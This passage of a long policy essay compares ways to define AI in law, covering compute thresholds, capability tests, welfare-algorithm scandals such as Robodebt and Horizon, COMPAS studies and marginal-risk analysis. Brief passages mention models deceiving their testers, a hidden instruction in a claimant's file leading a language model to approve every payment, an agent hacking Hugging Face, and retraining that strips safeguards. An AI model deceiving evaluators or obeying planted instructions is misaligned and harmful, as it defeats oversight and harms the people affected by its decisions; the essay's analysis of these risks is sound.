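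Distillation causes a similar problem. Suppose a company pays for access to the model with 400 billion parameters, has it write 5 trillion tokens of text, and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Writing takes only two operations per weight for each token, because the large model is not correcting its weights:

- Writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴
- Training the small model: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³

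Under the Commission's guidelines, the company counts both figures but not the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model. The total is about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU's threshold, though the small model may have acquired many of the large one's abilities. If the text was already public, the company doesn't have to count the computation used to generate it either. The guidelines treat later work by the original developer as part of the same model, so a company that distils its own model may have to count the large model's training, but other companies don't.

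Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation when they run it. A model that works through a hard problem in 100,000 tokens instead of 500 uses about 200 times as much computation and will often give a better answer. This computation doesn't count as training, and Bogen doubts that SB 53 accounts for it or for the software that lets a model use tools and check its work.

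It is also unclear how to count compute when one company modifies another's model. The Commission generally treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the compute needed to train the model with 70 billion from scratch. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute, yet it may make the model more dangerous than a much larger modification to improve its Portuguese would.

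California's SB 53 adds the computing power used for original training and later modifications together, so a model might be a frontier model without having a frontier developer. Suppose one company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The finished model is above the 10²⁶ threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has done so alone.

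Even with an ordinary training run, it can be unclear whether a model near the threshold has crossed it, because the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms, but reply that the threshold only selects models for a closer look and takes little effort to apply. A developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do, and most companies can see at once that they are far below the threshold. The Commission considers compute the most suitable criterion at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single figure. Stan Adams, who covers the guidelines in Cavello and colleagues'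 handbook, calls the choice an understandable gamble, since regulators can either cover most of the foreseeable risk this way or spend far more trying to cover the unusual cases too.

This is a good reply for models above the line. If a harmless model crosses it, the EU has a procedure for releasing the developer from the extra duties, and in California the mistake mostly means extra paperwork. The reply is weaker for models below the line, because a first filter needs a way to catch what it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model as subject to the extra duties. California and New York have no such power, so a distilled model with dangerous abilities would stay outside their laws until legislators changed them, even if the danger were well known. New York's original clause on distillation would have partly solved this problem.

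### Testing for dangerous abilities

Legislators could instead define these models by what they can do. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did this for "dual-use foundation models", which had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards. A definition based on capability is much closer to what people fear than a count of multiplications, and it could cover a small distilled model as easily as a large one.

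Someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, so the law must first specify which models need testing. If all of them do, every student who trains a small model has to check whether it can design a pathogen. The American government avoided this problem by going back to compute thresholds. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rules under the order set one at 10²⁶ operations and a lower one at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

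Testing also happens only after a model is built, and by then thieves may have copied it or the developer's staff may be using it for sensitive work. The results depend on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to run weak tests, and Adams warns that sophisticated models may learn to deceive the people testing them. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, and Stan says the Commission's own evaluation unit has a staff of 36. "Substantially lowering the barrier" is a matter of degree, so two honest laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it does so.

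These problems make capability tests a poor way to decide whom a law covers, but they matter less when a compute threshold is used for that instead. California and New York already combine the two. Large developers above the compute threshold must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they test for those capabilities and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The main weakness is that each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both comply, though the public could at least compare their descriptions.

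### Putting the duties on the company

The other alternative is to regulate the developer as a company. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models against theft, what it lets unreleased models do internally and whether it hides accidents. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. If a company's duties covered all its models, it could not escape them by distilling a large model into a small one or by using more computation at run time.

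The states define a large company by its revenue, which is easy to check but does not track danger very well. Suppose a start-up with no product and no revenue last year has raised $2 billion from investors and can afford to train a model above 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53 it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but not write a safety framework. New York's original test, which counted spending on compute, would have classed it as a large developer. But companies could then have disputed which experiments count towards the cost of a training run.

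A law that regulates companies also has to define which companies it covers. Many supermarket chains have revenue above $500 million and use machine learning to predict how much milk to order. California and New York exclude them with the compute threshold, so their revenue test only narrows the group of companies that already meet it. A law without that threshold would need another way to identify AI developers, which would again require defining AI. Bogen also notes that tests based on company size may miss small organisations that build dangerous models. This matters more as training gets cheaper, and especially if the organisation publishes its model for anyone to download.

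### Harmful systems that are small

Some small models could contribute to the disasters these laws are meant to prevent. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, but it does not write text or make pictures. It therefore fails the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, and a California court would probably not call its training data a "broad data set". The lower American threshold for biological models was meant to cover such models, but the order that set it was revoked in January 2025. Supporters of a narrow law could revive that threshold without giving up their main argument, though they would then have to define two classes of model.

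Other small systems harm people one at a time. The Commission gives the example of an image generator with a billion parameters that took about 10²³ operations to train, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of the American one. A model of that size could still make a sexual picture of a classmate. In the same handbook, Ranjit Singh writes that civil rights and labour groups criticised the presidential order's most concrete category of model for concentrating on national security. They feared that it would crowd out discussion of surveillance, discrimination and harm at work.

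The benefits office's regression is smaller still. Fitting three weights to several thousand old cases might take ten million operations, a billion billion times fewer than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The Idaho spreadsheet that cut people's health care benefits may have involved no training. Supporters of this view would leave both programs to ordinary law, though in Idaho the court ruled against the cuts only after they had harmed people.

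## Whether simple algorithms cause the same harms

The Idaho spreadsheet would be weak evidence on its own, but courts and public inquiries have examined several much larger failures, and in most of them the program did arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. People who want a broad definition of AI, or none, often say that simple programs cause the same harms as AI. This could mean that simple programs do as much damage or that they do the same kinds of damage, and the evidence is much stronger for the first claim.

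### Robodebt and the division by 26

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared those reports with yearly pay records from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps:

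1. Take a person's pay for the year from the tax records.
2. Divide it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

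This works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the benefit rules, that an unemployed person receives $500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman who is out of work from July to December truthfully reports no earnings and receives $500 for each of 13 fortnights. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, so by the end of the tax year in June she has earned $26,000.

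- Averaged income: 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit due on that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50
- Supposed overpayment: 500 − 50 = $450 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: 13 × 450 = $5,850

She owes nothing. Her reports and the tax records are accurate. The whole debt comes from moving half her pay into months when she earned none.

The calculation was reliable only for claimants with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed government data for the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, ANU Reporter recounts. He explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

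To cancel the debt, the woman would have to prove what she earned each fortnight, perhaps several years earlier, since the scheme went back to 2010–11. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement, noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that people often struggled to find old payslips and bank statements. If they sent too little evidence, the system treated the average as their real income.

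The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement and referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, in addition to the refunds and the A$112 million from the first settlement. It includes compensation for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt materially contributed to the death.

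Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By May 2017 a tribunal had rejected it in about 29 cases, and Murphy criticised the government for neither following those decisions nor appealing against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded in April 2017 that it was lawful, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that another had misled a partner department while the proposal was on its way to cabinet.

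Robodebt would not count as AI under the EU's definition, because a person chose the rule of dividing income by 26. None of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mentions AI. For automated decisions in government, the commission recommended a clear way to seek review, an explanation in plain language, access to the algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit them. These measures would suit a neural network equally well, which supports the decision-based view. The case counts somewhat against relying on general law, because income averaging was already unlawful and the government kept doing it for more than four years.

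### A fraud detector and an accounting system

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same calculation two years before Robodebt began. Its MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When an employer reported earnings as a quarterly total, the program could spread the total evenly over the weeks, which made someone who had worked only part of the quarter appear to have hidden income.

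Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS then treated the mismatch as possible fraud. It sent claimants multiple-choice questions, often to an online account they no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. These claimants had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times its value. The state took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. Human involvement helped, but 44% of the roughly 31,000 cases where staff had played some part were still wrong. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. As far as the court records show, MiDAS applied rules that people had written, so it would fall outside the EU's definition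 of AI.

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. It was not designed to detect wrongdoing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist, and that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this was possible before the Post Office began using the software in 1999. In 2015, a postmaster in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen froze, she kept pressing the key, and the system recorded the delivery four times, so her branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

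The Post Office insisted that its data was reliable. It made postmasters repay the missing money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and postmasters had little chance of finding such evidence in software that only Fujitsu could inspect. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted across the United Kingdom. By June 2025 the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. The inquiry's chair could not establish the cause of each death, but he thought the connection was a real possibility.

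Horizon is further from AI than any other program discussed here. It used written rules, made no prediction and recommended nothing. Managers and prosecutors made the decisions, using its figures as evidence. A law covering any computation used as a basis for a decision could still have applied, but only if somebody had thought to treat accounting software as a decision system. Richardson's refusal to exempt accounting software as a class therefore seems wise.

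### Two programs that are harder to classify

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the case people most often describe as an AI disaster. Between roughly 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many lost their homes or jobs, and more than a thousand of their children went into care. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

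From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score how likely each new application was to contain mistakes. Officials checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches. Because the model had learned from data, it would probably count as AI under the EU's definition.

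But the model only chose whom to check. The authority's strict reading of the benefits law ruined families. If a parent received €15,000 towards a €17,000 childcare bill but could prove payment of only €1,500 of her own €2,000 share, the authority could reclaim the whole €15,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to hundreds of families at a time because they suspected the families' childcare agency, and they chose those agencies themselves. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the Dutch parliament's committee of inquiry blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges.

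The model contributed to the harm by steering checks towards people without Dutch citizenship, which exposed them more often to a rule that could bankrupt anyone. Officials who opened a file because of a high score received no explanation of the score. Machine learning therefore affected who was harmed, and perhaps how many people were, but it had much less effect on how severe the harm was.

England's 2020 exam grades are difficult to classify for a different reason. When the pandemic cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive. For larger classes, the core of the calculation was:

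P = c + r × (q − p)

For the top grade, A*, c is the share of the school's students who achieved it in the previous three years. National data gives q, the share expected from this year's class given their earlier exam results, and p, the same figure for the previous classes. The share of this year's students whose earlier results were available is r. If c is 10%, q is 12%, p is 8% and r is 0.9, then P is 13.6%, or about four A* grades in a class of 30. The student the teacher ranked fifth could not receive an A*, however good she was.

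Ofqual's model lowered about 39% of grades from what teachers had predicted, and some students lost their university places. Ofqual gave teachers' predictions more weight when a class was too small for reliable statistics, which favoured private schools because they have more small classes. The government abandoned the model four days after publishing the results. Teachers' predictions had been generous, so many of the lowered grades were probably fair, but nobody could tell which ones.

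People wrote Ofqual's formula, but the numbers in it came from data, including the national relationship between earlier and later exam results. A lawyer could argue that deriving numbers this way is inference, but the European Commission would probably exclude the formula as simple prediction from averages, since it mostly repeats a school's past results with a correction. The classification would matter because the AI Act treats the evaluation of students as a high-risk use.

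### What turned errors into disasters

Every program in these cases made mistakes, but so do caseworkers and teachers. The damage depended mostly on how institutions used the output, as the table shows.

| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | Horizon | Dutch benefits | Exam grades | Does it need machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system or rule applied to thousands of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
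| People had to disprove the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Appeals failed, came too late or changed nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bad data, a faulty calculation or bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Officials trusted the output too much | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Sanction far larger than the alleged mistake | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
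| Harmful pattern learned from past cases | No | No | No | Yes | Arguably | Yes |

Automation of any kind can spread harm at scale. Before Robodebt, Australian staff reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its height the scheme reportedly sent out that many letters a week. The agency had long used the shortcut of dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, but this caused harm nationwide once the agency stopped asking employers for payslips, which was slow.

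The burden of proof matters more than the table can show, because it determines whether the process corrects its own errors. If Robodebt's program had only suggested cases for caseworkers to investigate, they would have caught most of the false debts by checking payslips. Instead, the agency treated silence as an admission, though many people had good reasons for not responding. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability or distress. The agency was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying them on their files often lapsed.

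Appeals failed in more than one way. Horizon's victims lost in court because judges trusted the computer's records. Robodebt's victims often won at the tribunal but could not stop the agency from doing the same thing to other people. Ending Robodebt required someone with the power to stop the whole scheme, which more individual appeals would not have done.

The five cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often simple programs cause harm or whether AI would have done better. But they do show that a program isn't safe just because it lacks machine learning, so drafters should be careful when exempting simple tools by name. One Washington State bill, quoted by EPIC, excludes calculators and spreadsheets, but only when they do not automate, aid or replace a decision about someone's welfare or rights. Without that condition, a welfare agency could have argued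 that a program that divides by 26 is an exempt calculator.

Machine learning can make several of these causes worse. It lets agencies automate work that nobody could write rules for, such as reading a claimant's letters, so mass errors could occur in decisions that individual caseworkers still make. It may also make people trust the output more. But neither effect was needed to cause the harm in Australia, in Michigan or at the Post Office.

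### A direct comparison in criminal justice

None of these institutions ran a simple and a complex program on the same cases, so their failures don't show how the two compare. The best-known attempt at this comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants answer 137 questions, including how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and receive a risk score from 1 to 10, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains. Courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

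Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College used the records of 1,000 defendants from one county in Florida to write short descriptions giving each defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous offences, but not race. They paid 400 people online to read 50 descriptions each and predict who would reoffend within two years, and told them after each answer whether they were right. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and the majority view of the 20 people who read each case was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

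Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and tested it on all 7,214 defendants in the county's data. The table gives rounded results. The false alarm rate is the percentage of people not rearrested whom the method had predicted would be. The miss rate is the percentage of people rearrested whom the method had predicted would not be.

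| Method | Accuracy | False alarms, Black / white defendants | Misses, Black / white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, majority view, 1,000 cases | 67% | 37% / 27% | 29% / 40% |
| COMPAS, same 1,000 cases | 65% | 40% / 25% | 31% / 48% |
| Two-variable regression, all cases | 67% | 46% / 25% | 22% / 46% |
| COMPAS, all cases | 65% | 45% / 24% | 28% / 48% |

The racial gap is the more important result for defining AI. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones, a finding that *Algorithmic fairness* summarises. A model with two inputs, neither of them race, produced almost the same disparity, and so did people who did not know the defendants' race. Black defendants in the data had more previous convictions on average and were rearrested more often, perhaps partly because of where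 police patrol. Any method that relies on criminal records, whether a checklist or a neural network, will pass on such differences.

equivant, the maker of COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score, and that the study had no independent sample on which to validate its results. The first point is fair, but it hardly helps the company. If COMPAS uses only a few of the answers to predict reoffending, it is a fairly simple model itself, and its similarity to a two-variable regression is less surprising.

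Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the administrative office of the US courts, argued that the study's own figures favoured the software. COMPAS was more accurate than the average participant. It only equalled the accuracy of a group of twenty, but judges do not have twenty colleagues voting on each defendant.

The most useful follow-up is *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The researchers suspected that the original study had made the task too easy for people by giving them only a few relevant facts and correcting them after every answer. In contrast, a judge reads a thick file and may never learn what happened to the defendant. The researchers collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants, using four datasets, and gave feedback to only some of them.

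On the original data, the replication nearly matched the original result, with 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the replication's own logistic regression. But in the other three datasets, people did worse than the algorithms. When only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, COMPAS and the regression were right 89% of the time, while people without feedback were right only 60% of the time because they expected far too much violence. Accuracy is a poor measure when so few people are rearrested, since predicting that nobody would be also scores about 89%.

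Ranking defendants by risk is a better test. In one state's data, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten additional facts about each defendant, such as problems with work or alcohol. The half of defendants that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for a widely used checklist and 80% for a logistic regression.

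This follow-up weakens the claim that untrained people can match an algorithm, but the claim about simple models largely holds. The best performer was a logistic regression, the method whose status under the EU Act is disputed. It ranked people better when given more information, so two variables are not always enough. All these experiments concern predictions from a few facts about a person, not tasks such as recognising faces or writing letters, which a two-variable model cannot do.

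### Failures that need a learned model

Some failures do depend on machine learning, such as when a program learns a rule that nobody wanted. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced rules that people could read, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

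*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, explains that the team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same rule and might have learned others that nobody could find. Even a simple model can learn a dangerous rule from data, as the readable one did. But a doctor can notice the rule in a simple model and delete it, while in a model with billions of weights there may be no single place to look.

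Horizon is a partial counterexample, because its bugs also produced behaviour that nobody intended, and postmasters couldn't read the code. But Fujitsu's engineers could read it, and once they found a faulty instruction they could correct it and know what had changed. Developers can retrain a large language model to avoid a particular bad answer, but they can't be sure that it won't give a similar one to a slightly different question. A court could also overrule the decision to keep information about Horizon secret, but a court order would not make a neural network readable.

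Fabricated content is a clearer case, because a spreadsheet that produces a false debt can't also invent a judge's words to justify it. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the software used to penalise benefit claimants. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the Robodebt test case. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. If the third benefits office's language model cut off a claimant and gave a plausible but invented reason, she might waste her appeal on the wrong point.

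Language models can also follow instructions hidden in the material they are supposed to assess. If someone hides a sentence in a claimant's file telling the model to approve every payment, it may do so. The sentence would not affect the clerk's formula, and the regression would never receive it. AI agents can go wrong in even more ways. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face did so without a programmer writing down each step of the attack, whereas Robodebt could only send letters and claim debts.

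Because of these failures, the claim that simple programs cause "the same harms" is too strong. A claimant may lose the same rent money to a formula or a language model, but the office needs different precautions. It should check whether the formula's calculation is lawful and test it on cases of people with irregular pay. If it uses a language model, it also has to test whether the model invents reasons or follows hidden instructions, and repeat those tests after each update.

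### Schuett's two recruiting systems

Schuett criticised the EU's 2021 draft for treating all its listed techniques alike. He argued that recruiting software built on simple statistics does not carry the same risks as software that uses supervised learning. Taken literally, this contrast fails, because a logistic regression trained on past hiring decisions is both simple statistics and, by his own definition, supervised learning.

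He may have meant complex learned models, in which case he has a point about the kind of risk. In the mid-2010s Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers removed that effect but could not rule out that the tool discriminated in other ways, and Amazon dropped the project. A system that adds points for experience and deducts them for gaps would not have marked down CVs for that word unless someone had written a rule to do so.

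A simple scoring system might still have rejected many women, because deducting points for employment gaps penalises parental leave. The number of people harmed depends on how many employers use the system and whether rejected applicants can get someone to review the decision. Schuett himself writes elsewhere in the paper that supervised learning "is not inherently risky".

His remark is a reasonable argument for testing the two systems differently. An auditor can read the simple system's rules and calculate whom they disadvantage, but would have to search the complex system for patterns that nobody listed. The remark does little to justify leaving the simple system out of the law, since Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people while using less statistical analysis than either system.

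## How a threat analysis separates what AI adds from what any program could do

An analyst can use a threat model to see how recruiting software that follows written rules differs from software that learned from old CVs, but only if the model's entries are more specific than "AI might discriminate".

A complete entry identifies the source of the harm, which is whoever or whatever starts it, such as a thief, a careless employer or a faulty program. It also describes the pathway, the chain of steps from the source to the victim. The analyst then estimates the harm's likelihood and severity, and lists safeguards that could break the chain or limit the damage.

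### Replacing "AI" with "any program"

Suppose a company's list of risks has this entry on biased hiring.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | An employer that uses AI to screen job applications |
| Pathway | The AI deducts points for employment gaps, which more women have, and the employer rejects low scorers |
| Victim | Women who would have done the job well |
| Likelihood | High if nobody compares the results for men and women |
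| Severity | Lost wages, possibly for thousands of applicants |
| Safeguards | Compare pass rates; have a trained person review rejections |

An analyst can test the entry by replacing "AI" with "any program". Every line is still true, even for a spreadsheet. Both safeguards are worth having, but neither is specific to AI, and a company that applies them only to AI will fail to apply them to the spreadsheet in its personnel department.

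Entries like this are probably common, because much of what people call AI in decisions about individuals is simple. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* refers to a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, and a few hand-picked facts about each person.

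The entry changes if the analyst rewrites the pathway so that the program learns from past CVs to mark down wording that nobody listed, as Amazon's experimental tool did. A formula typed in by a clerk can't do that. The new pathway also needs a different safeguard, such as changing one word at a time in a test CV and checking whether the score changes.

Some threat descriptions become false when "AI" is replaced with "any program". Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice to trick her father into sending money. "A criminal uses any program to speak in the daughter's voice" is false, because a spreadsheet, for example, can't imitate a voice. Some of the safeguards are also specific to AI. The company that offers the voice model could require proof that the speaker has agreed to the copying, which would be pointless for a spreadsheet company to require. But the father's best protection is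 to call his daughter back on her usual number, which works just as well against a human mimic. Analysts therefore have to assess each safeguard separately, even when the threat clearly depends on AI.

The exercise is good at finding differences in kind but can miss differences in degree. People could make a fake sexual picture of a classmate with Photoshop long before image generators existed, so the pathway passes the replacement test. But Photoshop takes skill and time, and an image generator needs neither, so the harm is now much more likely even though the pathway has barely changed. An analyst who wants to know how much more likely it is has to measure the change.

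### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk with a given AI system minus the risk with the best tools otherwise available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around this idea for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models worried people because a developer can't recall the copies or see what users do with them. The method has six steps, which the researchers adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

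1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two cases and reached opposite results. In the first, the automated search for flaws in software, they rated the marginal risk as low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

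Their other case was sexual images of real people made without consent. The existing risk was high here too, since a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But users could adjust open models to depict a specific person, people without expertise could then use the adjusted models, and many of the models ran on a laptop or phone. There were already identifiable victims. The researchers rated the marginal risk as considerable. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, and more realistic to act against models tailored to this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

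The low rating for software flaws looks less justified now. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Mythos is a closed model, so this doesn't directly refute a claim about open ones, but it does undermine an assumption Kapoor and colleagues stated in their sixth step, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Because they stated the assumption, readers can see what to recheck, which is a good reason to write assumptions down.

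The researchers also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model and can't account for threats that nobody has thought of.

In a hypothetical example, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts at a fraud that succeeds 1% of the time without an AI tool and 3% of the time with it.

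- Without the tool: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 successes
- With the tool: 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 successes
- Marginal risk: 30 − 10 = 20 extra successes

This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the tool makes the fraud so easy that attempts double to 2,000, there will be 60 successes, or 50 more than before. An experiment that measured only the success rate would account for only 20 of those 50.

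### The moving baseline

Suppose the company then releases a successor with which the fraud succeeds 4% of the time, or in 40 of 1,000 attempts. That is 10 more successes than with the last release and 30 more than with neither tool. If the company had resolved never to add more than 20 but compared each release only with the one before, it could approve this successor, and the one after that, while the total kept rising.

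*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines that developers of the most capable models use, which include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The last two rise whenever a more dangerous model is released, which the paper calls the "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

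Some companies openly take other companies' models into account in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Google's policy about cases where another company's public model has reached the same level of dangerous capability with weaker protections. In such cases, Google would consider its own release less likely to "materially increase risk". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

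Comparing a tool only with its competitors can miss harm that the tools cause together. If two companies offer tools that are equally useful for fraud, either can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because the fraudsters would switch to the other. Each tool then has a marginal risk of zero, yet together they cause 20 extra frauds. The calculation gives the correct total only for someone who can decide about both tools at once, such as a regulator.

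Even the claim that nothing would change is often wrong. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, points out that accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users. So a company that weakens its protections because a rival did will probably cause additional harm. One company's lapse could also lead many others to lower their standards at the same time.

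A more basic objection is that victims bear the whole risk, not just the part that AI adds. If 40 people lose their savings, none of them will be comforted to hear that ten would have lost them anyway. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless.

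The conclusion is right, but the example is a weaker objection to marginal risk than to miscalculating it. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a month is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Closing one laboratory reduces this to 1%, so each adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone. Both are therefore at fault under marginal analysis. A company escapes blame under this analysis only when its product substitutes for another, as with the fraud tools, and the mistake in that case is letting each company treat the other's conduct as fixed.

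Defenders of marginal risk also point out that it is usually easier to measure than total risk, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* acknowledges, and that it answers the question a developer faces, which is what difference a release would make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, though it concedes that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". For open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds little if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models, and only light measures for those well behind.

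The recommendation uses the moving baseline. If the best closed model raises the fraud's success rate to 6%, an open model that raises it to 3% is well behind and qualifies for light measures, although it still adds 20 frauds compared with no tool. Reporting both figures is sensible. A developer deciding on one release can reasonably compare it with what is already available, but a government deciding whether AI has made fraud worse needs the pre-AI baseline.

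### Controlled trials of AI assistance

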